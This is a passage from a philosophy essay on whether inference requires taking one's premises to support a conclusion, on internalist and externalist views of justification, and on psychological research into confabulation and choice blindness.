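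4. If it is one, the taking condition applies to it, so she must also represent *these* two thoughts as supporting the conclusion.
5. To use that representation she must make a further inference, and so on. She never arrives.

Lewis Carroll published a version of this problem in 1895. If a rule of inference is just one more premise, a reasoner needs another rule to apply it.

Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, argues that no choice of content for the taking avoids both regresses. If the content is general, such as that any step of a certain kind is all right, the thinker must recognise that the step in front of her is of that kind and conclude that it is all right, which is an inference. If the content is about this particular step, the problem is that people can make endlessly many inferences they have never met before, so they can't have a separate taking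 stored for each. They would have to derive each one from something general, which again is an inference. Making the process subpersonal doesn't help, because a part of the brain can't complete an endless series of steps any more than a person can.

### Intuition and the backhand

Boghossian answers the ingress regress by saying that taking is an intuition, not a belief. An intuition is a conscious state in which something seems to be so. It can justify a belief without needing justification itself, as many philosophers think a visual experience can. So if it seems to the man that the rain supports the conclusion that the streets are wet, he doesn't first have to justify its seeming so.

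Smithies grants that appealing to intuitions stops the ingress regress but objects that it doesn't stop the other regress, because the thinker must also put the intuition to use. Intuitions are also conscious, so they cannot explain inferences that people make without conscious thought. And someone needs the concept of support before it can seem to her that one thing supports another. A toddler who infers from the sound of the door that her father is home probably lacks that concept.

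To stop the egress regress, Boghossian gives the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. According to Boghossian, this intention rationally controls what the player does, without his having to make any inference to apply it. If so, an intuition about support could guide a conclusion in the same way.

Smithies thinks that the player does infer. He would not have decided on a backhand unless he believed that the ball was coming to his left. He combines this belief with his conditional intention and arrives at the intention to hit a backhand now:

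1. If the ball comes to my left, I'll hit a backhand.
2. The ball is coming to my left.
3. So I'll hit a backhand now.

The tennis player has no time to run through the steps of the inference consciously. But Smithies argues that the beliefs and intentions are the player's own, not those of some system inside him, and that we could not explain why the stroke is rational without the inference. He admits that he has not shown that the kind of state Boghossian describes is impossible, only that the tennis player's case is not an example of it.

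The tennis player doesn't clearly favour either side. Smithies can count the stroke as the conclusion of an inference because he already accepts inferences that nobody makes consciously. Boghossian could say that the player is carrying out his intention, and that this isn't reasoning. Wright has an objection that works even if Boghossian is right about the player. If a state can guide someone rationally without her having to take anything to support the step she makes, then some rational steps don't need a taking. And if we have to allow such steps to make sense of inference, it's unclear why some inferences couldn't themselves be such steps. Going from "it rained" to "the streets are wet" seems as good a candidate as going from an intuition about support to the same conclusion. I think this leaves the taking condition unmotivated even if it is coherent.

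### A cancelled bike ride

The regresses concern whether anyone could meet the taking condition. Smithies also argues that people make many inferences without meeting it. In one example, you have planned a bike ride with a friend, and the forecast is for rain.

In the first version, you wonder what your friend will do. You decide they will cancel if it rains, you recall that it is going to rain, and you conclude that the ride is off. The premises and the conclusion are conscious. But you don't consider whether the premises support the conclusion, because by then it is obvious that they do.

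In the second version, you know from experience that your friend cancels when it rains. You see the forecast and conclude at once that the ride is off, without recalling your friend's habit. This reasoning is only partly conscious. Smithies adds that people can't always bring all the relevant background knowledge to mind when they infer something, because they can attend to only a few things at a time.

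In the third version, you go to bed wondering what your friend will do and wake up knowing that they will cancel. You drew the conclusion without conscious thought. If you ask yourself how you know, you can bring the forecast and your friend's habits to mind, so your grounds are accessible, but you didn't access them when you reached the conclusion.

Smithies argues that if reasoning can be partly unconscious, it can be wholly unconscious for the same reason. But even if any one part of reasoning can be unconscious, it doesn't follow that every part can be unconscious at once. Perhaps unconscious knowledge can contribute to an inference only when the person is consciously drawing a conclusion from something else. The third version therefore needs its own argument, and the best one is that your knowledge is hard to explain in any other way.

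Boghossian has three other explanations. One is that he could deny that you know the ride is off and say you merely have a reliable belief. Smithies sees no reason to concede this. Boghossian wants a person's grounds to be open to reflection, and yours are, as soon as you think about them.

Boghossian's second suggestion is that you wake up with an intuition that the ride is off, caused by your past experience of your friend but not necessarily inferred from it. Smithies replies that you can know this in the morning only if the beliefs you relied on from the night before were knowledge. If you had misread the forecast and your friend cancelled because of a cold, you would have been right that the ride was off, but you wouldn't have known it. Boghossian might say that a bad cause can spoil knowledge without being a premise, as bad light spoils seeing. But the forecast matters because of what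 you believed about the weather and whether you had good grounds for believing it. A premise matters in the same way, but light doesn't, because it can't be true or false.

His third suggestion is that you tacitly believed your premises supported the conclusion. Smithies agrees that reflective adults usually have such a belief, in the sense that they would defend their conclusions by citing their premises. But the condition requires them to draw the conclusion *because* of that belief, and sometimes they have the belief because they are already disposed to draw the conclusion. For example, people often test an argument by supposing its premises are true and seeing what they are then inclined to conclude. The suggestion also reopens the ingress regress. Boghossian stopped it by treating the taking as an intuition, which needs no justification because it is a conscious seeming. A tacit belief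 is not a conscious seeming, so we can ask again what justifies it.

### Inference without taking

Wright would drop the taking condition. On what he calls the Simple Proposal, someone infers a conclusion when she accepts some premises, moves to accept the conclusion, and does so for the reason that she accepts the premises. Whether she infers therefore depends on her actual reasons. What she would say about them is good evidence of what they are, but it doesn't make them her reasons.

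Wright compares inferring with ordinary action. A woman wants a beer, believes that there is a six-pack in the fridge, and heads for the kitchen. Her desire and her belief fully explain why she goes, and we need not add that she accepts a rule to do what she believes will satisfy her desires. If she constantly failed to act in that way, we would lose our grounds for saying that she had those beliefs and desires at all, rather than conclude that she had rejected the rule. Wright thinks that basic rules of inference work similarly. Luke, a boy playing hide-and-seek, sees his friend's bicycle leaning against a tree. He believes that his friend wouldn't hide where he had left his bicycle, so he concludes that his friend isn't there and looks elsewhere. His beliefs about where the bicycle is and where his friend would hide explain his conclusion, and he needn't accept a rule of logic as well.

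Wright admits that bad inferences are a problem for this comparison. Some people regularly reason from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it didn't rain" to "the streets are dry." Nobody has to reason like this to have beliefs, so something else must make it an inference. Wright says we could explain what does if we knew what it is to act for one reason and not another, but he offers no account of that. His proposal is therefore only as clear as the distinction between a reason and a mere cause. On this proposal, you could have inferred overnight that the ride was off, provided that your knowledge of the forecast and your friend was your reason for believing it. But Wright also describes inferring as a mental action, and it is strange to think of someone acting in her sleep.

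Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a more definite account, which distinguishes inference from association by what would change each. If you learned that bananas are really red and that someone had been playing an elaborate prank on you, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. Suppose instead that the thought of the American president always makes you think that the sun will one day explode. Learning that the two are unrelated won't break this association. You would need to have each thought repeatedly without the other.

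They call the basic kind of inference a *bare inferential transition*. It is a move from one sentence-like mental representation to another that happens because the structure of the first fits a logical rule built into the mind. Calling the rule "built in" means that the mind will make moves of that form unless something interferes. The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule or believe that it is correct, so Carroll's regress doesn't start.

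A *rich inferential transition* is one that the thinker is also disposed to endorse, by thinking "this, *therefore* that". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a logician with the radical view that "B" does not follow from "if A then B" and "A". She still makes bare transitions of this form, but she would refuse to endorse them. Other people would endorse the same step, so their transitions are rich. Neither kind of transition has to be conscious.

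Rich transitions do not quite give Boghossian what he wanted. Someone who makes one takes her premises to support her conclusion, in the sense that she would say "therefore". But on this account she draws the conclusion because of the built-in rule, not because she endorses the step, and she would have reached it even if she had been the radical logician.

The account also gives a way to test whether your thought about the bike ride is inferred or merely associated. Suppose that on the day before the ride your friend shows you a new waterproof and swears never to cancel for rain again. If rain and cancelled rides are merely linked in your mind, you will probably still wake up thinking that the ride is off, whereas if you infer overnight, you should wake up expecting to get wet. The test is less help when there is no obvious logical form. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, going from the thought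 that an apple is red to the thought that it is coloured is an inference only if you also have the thought that red things are coloured, and otherwise it is an association. They accept this result and treat it as a prediction that experiments could refute, but others may see it as a reason to doubt the theory.

### What is odd about denying the support

Ulf Hlobil proposed a substitute for the taking condition in 2014. G. E. Moore had noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. It would be very odd in a similar way to draw an inference by saying "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain doesn't support the claim that they are wet." As McHugh and Way report his view, Hlobil thinks it is either impossible or seriously irrational to infer a conclusion from a premise while judging that the premise doesn't support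 it. He wants theories of inference to explain this fact instead of assuming the taking condition from the start.

The taking condition would explain why it is odd to infer a conclusion from a premise while denying that the premise supports it. If inferring involves believing that the premise supports the conclusion, then someone who also denies this has contradictory beliefs. But McHugh and Way think we don't need this explanation. It is just as odd to believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. Yet a belief can't always involve a second belief that there is reason for the first, or everyone would need infinitely many beliefs. So it can be irrational to deny that one's belief has support even without a prior belief that it did. The explanation also fails if taking is an intuition, because it isn't irrational to reject an intuition. For example, a law that Frege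 once proposed still seems right to many people who reject it because they know it leads to a contradiction.

McHugh and Way require only that someone who infers be *committed* to the claim that her premises support her conclusion. This means that she would be irrational if she considered whether they do and then denied it or suspended judgement. She can be committed to this without having thought about it, just as people are committed to many consequences of their beliefs that have never occurred to them.

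This fits the cyclist who wakes up knowing. She did not take her reasons to support the conclusion while she slept, but if she now judged that the forecast and her friend's habits were no reason to think the ride is off, she would have to give up either that judgement or her belief that it is off. McHugh and Way also accept that people infer with an aim. Perhaps the cyclist already had that aim when she fell asleep, since she went to bed wondering whether the ride would go ahead, so this requirement may not exclude her.

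The requirement leaves out the sense people often have, when following an argument, that each step leads to the next. The philosopher Michael Dummett described someone who understands every line of a mathematical proof but can't see why one of the lines follows from those before it. Training might get him to make the step correctly every time, but he still wouldn't see why it was right. Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, proposes that he lacks a *feeling of reliability*. This feeling is about the step and makes the thinker more or less likely to trust it, but she doesn't need the concept of support to have it. It therefore requires less of her than a belief about support would, while still giving her some way to tell good steps from bad ones.

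Shea's proposal answers part of the worry about Church, who thought that the feeling of getting something right already contains a standard. The feeling is useful if it roughly tracks whether steps of that kind are reliable, and Shea thinks it does. It can still be wrong, as when people have it about invalid arguments. He doesn't claim that every inference must come with the feeling, so his proposal can accommodate the cyclist, whose belief might start as a hunch and feel well founded only when she remembers the forecast.

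According to Shea, the philosopher Susanna Siegel goes further and argues that people can infer without any self-awareness or anything like a taking. For her, the important question is how the step affects whether the person is reasonable. This matters when the grounds are bad. Suppose an unfair prejudice against your friend leads you overnight to conclude that they will let you down. You wake up sure that the ride is off, with no idea why. If you inferred this from the prejudice, your conclusion is as unreasonable as the prejudice was. It would be hard to see why it was unreasonable if it had just happened to you, like a headache. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a similar example of Siegel's, in which Jill's false belief makes Jack's face look angry to her. Siegel holds that the way his face looks then gives Jill no good reason to think he is angry.

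### Can part of a person infer?

If people can infer without being aware of it, perhaps their visual systems can infer too. In 1867 the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception relies on unconscious inferences from effects on the nerves to their causes outside the body. Many scientists still explain vision this way. For example, the apparent size of an object is proportional to its apparent distance times the angle it takes up in the eye. When two equal bars lie across a picture of railway tracks running into the distance, the upper one looks longer. It is as if the visual system had concluded that the upper bar was further away and so had to be bigger. On more recent theories, the brain calculates how probable various causes are, given the signals it receives.

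Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, argue that no subpersonal system infers anything:

1. An inference needs a subject who makes it, and who takes the premises to support the conclusion or is at least disposed to treat the step as correct.
2. The person herself doesn't make the visual system's supposed inferences. She has no access to them, and a toddler who sees perfectly well may not have the concepts of an angle or of multiplication.
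3. So there would have to be another subject inside her, a homunculus, to make them.
4. The visual system is not such a subject.
5. So nobody makes these inferences, and they are not inferences.

The first step assumes a loose version of the taking condition, which Wright or Smithies would reject. But the reasons for the fourth step don't depend on that condition. Ludwig and Munroe argue that a state is a belief only if its role is to guide action given what someone wants. The visual system has a function, as the small intestine does, but neither wants anything. They also argue that having a concept requires being able to apply it in a range of situations. A scientist who has the concept of an angle can apply it to roofs and billiards, whereas the visual system uses angles only to work out what is in front of the eyes. Someone who drops the taking condition could therefore still accept that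 the visual system doesn't infer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who accept far more unconscious inference, agree that some rule-governed processes in early vision aren't inferences, because the rules aren't rules of logic.

Ludwig and Munroe also argue that if homunculi explained how a person perceives and thinks, we would then have to explain how the homunculi think. If we appealed to smaller homunculi, the explanation would never end. If we could at some point explain a homunculus without mentioning inferences, we could have explained the person that way from the start, without homunculi.

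Presumably nerves and chemistry also explain how a person works out that the streets are wet, and it doesn't follow that she made no inference. Ludwig and Munroe can reply that her case is different because we have other evidence that people infer. People tell us about their inferences, defend their conclusions and change their minds. Nobody has access to the visual system's inferences, so the only support for them is that they would help to explain perception. If something else explains perception equally well, that support disappears.

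They don't want scientists to stop talking about inference in vision. They call these visual processes "ratiomorphic", meaning that their causes and effects are organised like steps in reasoning. Thinking of them this way helps scientists predict illusions and look for the mechanisms behind them, even if nothing in the visual system has premises or conclusions.

The philosopher Michael Rescorla holds that the inferences are real. He argues that the success of theories describing the brain as calculating probabilities is evidence that it does calculate them, just as the success of physics is evidence for gravity. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks he overstates how successful the theories have been. The reviewer also thinks the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Rescorla accepts that current models contain idealisations known to be false and that better theories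 may replace them. Ludwig and Munroe could agree with that and expect the better theories not to use the word "inference".

None of this counts against the cyclist who wakes up knowing that the ride is cancelled. Ludwig and Munroe set aside unconscious processes that a person could in principle become aware of, such as hers. She has the concepts of rain and cancelling, she wants to know whether to get up early, and she can recover her premises when she thinks about it. Her position would be much less secure if she woke up with the same belief and could find no basis for it, however long she looked.

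## Can a belief be well grounded if the believer cannot give the grounds?

Suppose the cyclist can find no basis for her belief that the ride is off, but whatever produces such beliefs in her nearly always produces true ones. Most *internalists* would say her belief is not justified. They hold that what justifies a belief must lie within the believer's perspective, usually in the sense that she could become aware of it by reflecting. *Externalists* deny this requirement, and many think a reliable connection to the truth can be enough.

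According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, internalists say that if two people are internally alike, the same beliefs are justified for both. Externalists say that the two could still differ, for instance because only one of them forms beliefs reliably. Internalists disagree among themselves about what "internal" means. *Accessibilists* count only what a person can reach by reflection, while *mentalists* count her mental life more generally. If the cyclist has a belief about the forecast that she can't retrieve, a mentalist could let it justify her conclusion, but an accessibilist could not. Neither view requires her to put her grounds into words.

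Internalists often argue that justification should guide people. If two situations seem the same to someone in every relevant way, they say, it would be odd if she ought to believe something in one and suspend judgement about it in the other. Externalists reply that people can't always tell whether a rule applies to them. A rule against going to bed angry, for example, applies even to someone who hasn't noticed that she is angry.

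Internalists also imagine a person whose experiences match ours but come from a deceiving demon. Her methods are unreliable, yet she seems as justified as we are. Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, thinks externalists have struggled to explain this, although they can plausibly explain why justified beliefs are likely to be true.

### The chick sexer

Hatcheries sort male chicks from female soon after hatching, when the two look almost identical. In the story philosophers tell, an expert picks up a chick, says "male" or "female", and is nearly always right, but has no idea how she does it. A simple reliabilist, who thinks that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, concludes that the expert's beliefs are justified. Examples like this have persuaded some other philosophers that people can know things it isn't rational for them to believe.

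An internalist can accept that the sexer's beliefs are justified if she knows her own record, because she can reflect that this chick strikes her as male and that such impressions have been right thousands of times. The two sides disagree only about a sexer who has never learned how accurate she is.

Real chick sexers are less mysterious than the one in the story. They open the chick's vent and look for a small bump that their teachers have described to them. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar asked untrained people to sex chicks from photographs of their vents, and they did only slightly better than chance. After reading brief instructions about where to look and what shape to look for, they did about as well as a sample of professionals, though sorting live chicks at speed still takes a lot of practice. So a sexer who can't explain a particular judgement may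 still be relying on something that other people can describe.

### Norman the clairvoyant

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described a case in which the believer has no track record to cite. His character Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, though he has no other evidence about where the President is.

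BonJour concludes that Norman's belief isn't justified, and that externalist theories that count it as knowledge must therefore be wrong. To see the appeal of this, suppose Norman has a neighbour who is equally sure that the President is in New York, but only because of a random disturbance in his brain. Neither man can find anything in favour of his belief except that he has it. If the neighbour ought to suspend judgement, it is hard to see how Norman could be entitled to keep believing. And if a newspaper reported that the President was in Chicago, Norman would have nothing to weigh against the report except his certainty.

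Some externalists respond with an example from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at a friend's house, where her friend's father is generous and polite. She leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. When she thinks back over the evening, she can't find anything he did that would justify this, and she would say she "just knows". In fact he is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up subtle cues. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows he is racist and that her belief is justified.

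Nour's belief does seem better justified than Norman's, but this may be because she has more information. She spent the evening with the man, and she presumably knows that people can often sense hostility without being able to say how. An internalist could count this as accessible evidence. The cases would be parallel only if Nour had no idea whether her impressions of people are ever right, and then it would be less obvious that her belief is justified.

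Externalists can also deny that their theories commit them to defending Norman's belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of them require both reliability and something of the believer, such as an intellectual virtue. Norman's case is therefore a problem mainly for those who think reliability is enough.

### Guessing what one cannot see

Damage to the brain's primary visual cortex can leave a person reporting that he sees nothing in part of his visual field. In 1974 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described such a patient, D.B. When they asked him to point to lights he said he couldn't see, or to guess a line's orientation, he did far better than chance. He was surprised to hear this, because he thought he had only been guessing. Weiskrantz called the condition blindsight.

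D.B.'s case resembles Norman's, but if D.B. was only guessing that the line was vertical, he had no belief for either side to call justified. Block's super-blindsighter, who does form beliefs, is a better test. A simple reliabilist thinks those beliefs are justified, while an accessibilist disagrees for much the same reason as Smithies and Weiss.

Blindsight may also not be entirely unconscious. Some researchers suspect that patients have faint or degraded visual experiences that they are reluctant to call seeing. If so, the patients may have accessible grounds after all.

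Once someone tells D.B. his results, he can reason that he is inclined to say "vertical" and that such guesses are usually right. He then has a ground he can state, and an internalist can accept a belief based on it. But this is a new reason to trust the guess, and he still has no access to the old ground, which is whatever makes him guess "vertical". The same is true of a chick sexer who sees her results for the first time.

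### Forgotten and misreported evidence

Forgotten evidence is a harder problem for internalists, because it affects a large share of what people believe. Sally, for example, believes that broccoli is healthy. She read it in a reputable source years ago but has forgotten which one. If only evidence she can now recall could justify her belief, it would seem unjustified, and so would most people's beliefs about history and geography.

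The philosophers Richard Feldman and Earl Conee defend internalism by replying that Sally still has present evidence, such as the conscious qualities of her recollection. She might add that what she seems to remember is usually true. The philosopher Alvin Goldman responds with a case in which she got the idea from a clearly disreputable source and has forgotten that too. She could have the same feeling of remembering, so Feldman and Conee may have to say that her belief is now justified. Goldman finds it hard to believe that an irresponsible belief becomes responsible merely because the believer has forgotten its source.

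Both sides are partly right. If Sally has no hint that her source was bad, it would be unfair to call her unreasonable today, but her belief still has a poor basis. Forgetting also makes a belief harder to correct, even when the source was good. If the original article's author confesses that he invented his results, Sally may read about the scandal without realising that it bears on her belief about broccoli.

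Other people give the wrong grounds for their beliefs. In an example from the philosopher Ted Warfield, a speaker counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. There are really 52, because he counted one person twice when she changed seats. He seems to know that he has enough handouts, although the premise he would cite is false. Ball and Blome-Tillmann, in *Inferential Knowledge, Counter Closure, and Cognition*, argue that his knowledge rests on a different, tacit inference. He knows that his count came to 53, which supports the belief that there are about 53 people, and that belief supports his conclusion.

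They support this diagnosis with a similar example about a watch, asking what would happen if someone corrected the stated premise. In the handout case, the speaker would presumably still believe that he had enough handouts if he learned that he had miscounted by one. This fits their view but doesn't prove it, since he might work out the rougher premise only when someone corrects him.

Ball and Blome-Tillmann also distinguish a ground that someone uses from one that is merely available. In their example, Sam has drawn a series of red balls from a bag, putting each one back, and needs one more red draw to know that the next ball will be red. She knows that a colleague drew a red ball from the same bag that morning, but this has slipped her mind. She could recall it and would then have enough evidence. But she hasn't used it, so they deny that she knows the next ball will be red. So being able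 to give a good ground afterwards doesn't show that a belief was well grounded all along.

### Knowing more than we can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He pointed out that we can recognise a familiar face among a million others, yet usually can't say how. On his account, we rely on the features while attending to the face as a whole, so we can't specify those features. He thought all knowledge, including the kind found in textbooks, has roots in such *tacit knowledge*.

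Polanyi considered the objection that people only lack the means to express what they know. The police, for example, can show a witness pictures of noses and mouths, and she can put together a good likeness of the face she saw. Polanyi replied that she knew the face before she had the pictures. To use them, she must also match them with what she remembers, and she can't say how she does that.

This shows that people have knowledge they can't yet express, but not that nobody could ever express it. In the 1980s, engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita were struggling to design a machine that kneaded dough properly. One of the team, Ikuko Tanaka, became an apprentice to a hotel's head baker and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The twist was a part of his skill that, like the chick's bump, had gone unstated until somebody looked closely.

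In other cases, a skill can be described, but the description doesn't teach it. Polanyi gave a rule for how sharply a bicycle must turn to stay balanced, given its speed and how far it is leaning. Most cyclists have never heard of the rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright. So even if we could state everything someone relies on, we might not be able to pass on her ability to use it.

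### Why the plays cannot be replaced by an argument

Ebels-Duggan makes the stronger claim that nobody could fully state a reader's reasons for admiring Shakespeare. She contrasts loving the plays with putting a coin in a vending machine. You don't normally think "I want a drink, and this is how to get one" when you put the coin in, but that would accurately reconstruct your reasoning. She denies that any such reconstruction could capture what a reader appreciates in the plays.

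Ebels-Duggan (2018), in *Love (of God) as a Middle Way Between Dogmatism and Hyper-Rationalism*, defends this by comparing love with belief in a mathematical theorem:

1. If a sound argument fully stated the reasons for an attitude, anyone who followed it could thereby come to have the attitude, just as anyone who follows a proof comes to believe the theorem.
2. Nobody can come to love Shakespeare's plays just by following an argument.
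3. So no argument fully states the reasons for loving them.
4. But someone who has read and appreciated the plays does have good reasons for loving them.
5. So people can have good reasons that nobody can fully state.

The first step is doubtful when applied to attitudes other than belief. You could give me every reason to fear a dog, and I could agree with all of them and still feel no fear. It wouldn't follow that you had left a reason out. Ebels-Duggan herself says that judging someone lovable is different from loving him. Perhaps an argument fails to make people love Shakespeare because love isn't a response to arguments, rather than because the argument is incomplete.

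She could restate her case in terms of belief, since the student who has read the plays also has better grounds for *believing* that Shakespeare is great than the student who memorised a list. But the first student might have a better grasp of reasons that a teacher could state. Similarly, a driver who sees a cyclist behind her and a driver who hears about him from a passenger can both slow down for the same reason, that he is there, though the first is more directly aware of that fact.

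Ebels-Duggan comes close to accepting this. She says that "he is valuable" in a sense fully captures your reasons for loving someone. But those words wouldn't help a sincere listener who couldn't see what you saw in him. This suggests a weaker conclusion, that words can't give another person the grasp of a reason that experience provides. That still shows that a person can have excellent reasons without being able to convince a sceptic.

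It also supports Ebels-Duggan's case against *hyper-rationalism*, the view that people are entitled to a commitment only if they can answer every intelligible question about it. Some students in introductory ethics classes demand an argument even for the claim that torture is wrong. She doubts that they are unsure, and thinks they have learned that philosophers expect an argument for everything. The opposite mistake is *dogmatism*, accepting something with no insight into the reasons for it. She argues that people who appreciate something firsthand avoid both mistakes.

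### Prejudice

A landlord shows a flat to an applicant and comes away certain that the man is untrustworthy. He can't say why, but he feels he has seen what the man is like. He is actually reacting to the man's accent. If we don't fault someone who loves Shakespeare for being unable to state her reasons, it is hard to see why we should fault the landlord for being unable to state his.

Ebels-Duggan doesn't discuss this objection in either paper, but she could reply in several ways. One reply is that someone can state reasons for a belief without being justified in holding it. The landlord could say that the man arrived late and was vague about his job, even if he overlooked both in other applicants. So requiring him to state his reasons wouldn't always expose his prejudice, though it would give other people something to check.

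She could also say that many prejudices don't come from experience of the people they concern. If the landlord distrusts the man because of what his own father used to say about foreigners, he is like the student who memorised the list. But prejudice can distort experience. The psychologist Phillip Goff and his colleagues reported in 2014 that people tend to see black children as older and less innocent than white children. Someone who sees children this way may sincerely say he is judging by what is in front of him.

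A further reply relies on her view that every person has incomparable value, so loving someone is always an appropriate response to him. If she is right, anyone who experiences another person as worthless is mistaken, however vivid the experience. But the landlord may think only that the applicant won't pay the rent, and the value of persons doesn't settle whether he will.

Ebels-Duggan's best reply is that having reasons must involve more than feeling sure. She says that people who love something must themselves be responding to reasons, and that love can give them insight into reasons that would exist even if they felt differently. The landlord isn't responding to any sign of dishonesty, since the landlord would have trusted the same man if he had spoken with a different accent. Nour, by contrast, would presumably have felt at ease with an equally polite host who had no contempt for Arabs.

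Externalists can easily explain why Nour is better off than the landlord, since only her conviction depends on what it is about. Internalists will find this harder if the two have equally strong impressions and similar background beliefs. Ebels-Duggan's view is in between. She wants people to have access to their reasons, and at least some insight into whether their experience justifies their commitments. She could say that Nour grasps a reason while the landlord only seems to grasp one. As with the dreamer, his failure to notice his mistake doesn't mean that nobody can tell when they are right, although the landlord would say that he is the one who can tell.

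In her 2015 chapter *Autonomy as Intellectual Virtue*, Ebels-Duggan argues that education should encourage intellectual charity and humility. A humble landlord could keep some impressions he couldn't explain, but he would treat his certainty as one piece of evidence. Before turning the man away, he would check the man's references and consider how he himself had treated earlier applicants with the same accent.

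## How well do people know why they judged or chose as they did?

The landlord who reacted to an applicant's accent might believe, and tell a colleague, that he turned the man down for arriving late. Someone who sincerely gives a false or unfounded account of why they acted or judged as they did is *confabulating*. If people do this often, their accounts of their own reasons are weak evidence of what those reasons are, and their denial that something influenced them is weak evidence that it didn't.

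Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. On their view, a woman who explains why she likes a colleague mentions whatever fits her theory of what makes people likeable, rather than reporting something she has observed in her own mind. Everyone around her probably shares that theory. Her answer may be true, since such theories are often right, but a stranger with the same theory could have given it. Nisbett and Wilson therefore predicted that people will explain themselves correctly when what influenced them is noticeable and is the sort of thing they expect to matter, and incorrectly otherwise.

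### Four identical pairs of stockings

Their best-known evidence comes from a display of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Sandis (2015) quotes their account in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*. They asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and then why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. People were readier to talk about features like the knit or how sheer the stockings were.

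These figures show that position affected the group, but not which shoppers it affected. About 13 of the 52 would have picked the pair on the right by chance, so some of those who denied that position mattered were probably correct, but they can't all have been.

It is also unclear whether position itself influenced the shoppers' choices. Wilson and Nisbett suggested in 1978 that the shoppers may have preferred whatever they saw last. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks developed this objection in 2014. Suppose a shopper works along the table from left to right, compares each pair with the one before, and keeps the later pair whenever she finds no difference. She will end up with the rightmost pair, and she can truthfully say that she ignored where the stockings were. This would vindicate her denial that position influenced her, but not her claim that her pair was sheerer.

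Nisbett and Wilson relied on many other experiments. In one from 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions, and led some of them to feel they had chosen to do so. Those people's opinions moved towards what they had written. But when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one. Since they didn't know their opinions had changed, they could hardly have explained the change correctly.

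Other parts of the case are weaker. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know whether people whose behaviour changed most in such experiments also reported the greatest change in how they felt, so they wrote to the researchers who had run them. Only three still had the data and could supply the figures. The correlation was close to zero in all three cases. This is suggestive, but three replies are too few to support a general claim about self-knowledge.

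### Explaining a choice one never made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a conjuror's trick to hand the person the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about 13% of these swaps at the time. Even if we count people who later claimed to have suspected something, they detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other swapped trials, people explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had.

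The researchers call this *choice blindness* (Vogel, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*), and it also affects moral opinions. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (Keeling, 2018) describes a 2012 study in which people rated their agreement with ethical statements from 1 to 9. The experimenters secretly reversed some of the statements and read them back. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of two altered answers as their own. Two people who had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent went on to explain why nobody should ever hurt the innocent.

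The reasons these people gave can't have been their reasons for the original answer, because those reasons support the opposite answer. They might still be their reasons for what they now think. Hall and his colleagues believe the trick can change people's attitudes, and if so, the participants are wrong about their past view but perhaps not about their present one.

Johansson and Hall also compared the explanations people gave after a swap with those they gave when they had received the right photograph. Both were about equally confident, detailed and emotional. This suggests that confabulation is hard to recognise by its tone, but it doesn't show that the ordinary explanations were also false. Hubacher Haerle, in *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, adds that people rarely have to explain their choices to someone who has just secretly reversed them. It is therefore uncertain how much the way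 people explain their choices when deceived reveals about how they explain them in ordinary life.

### Moral judgements that people struggle to defend

Around 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students about several stories, in a study they never formally published. In the most famous story, an adult brother and sister have sex once. They use contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they gave a reason, such as the danger of a disabled child, Murphy pointed out that the story ruled it out. In a later account that Sandis quotes, Haidt says the students offered one reason after another and rarely changed their minds. One said she couldn't change her mind but didn't know how to show what she felt. Haidt and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*, and Haidt took it to show that people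 usually judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this in 2015. They found that many people didn't believe that what the siblings did was harmless, even though the story said it was, so they had an obvious reason to condemn it. A story could also say that a drunk driver got home without hitting anyone, but that wouldn't show that he was right to drive. Other people thought that incest was wrong whether or not it did harm. Royzman and his colleagues set aside everyone who endorsed either kind of reason and questioned the few remaining people further. Of 53 participants, only one still seemed dumbfounded.

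But people can endorse a reason on a questionnaire without having judged for that reason, as Cillian McHugh and his colleagues objected in 2020. They proposed counting harm as someone's reason only if she also mentions it unprompted and applies it consistently in other situations. Few people met all these conditions, so by this standard dumbfounding did occur.

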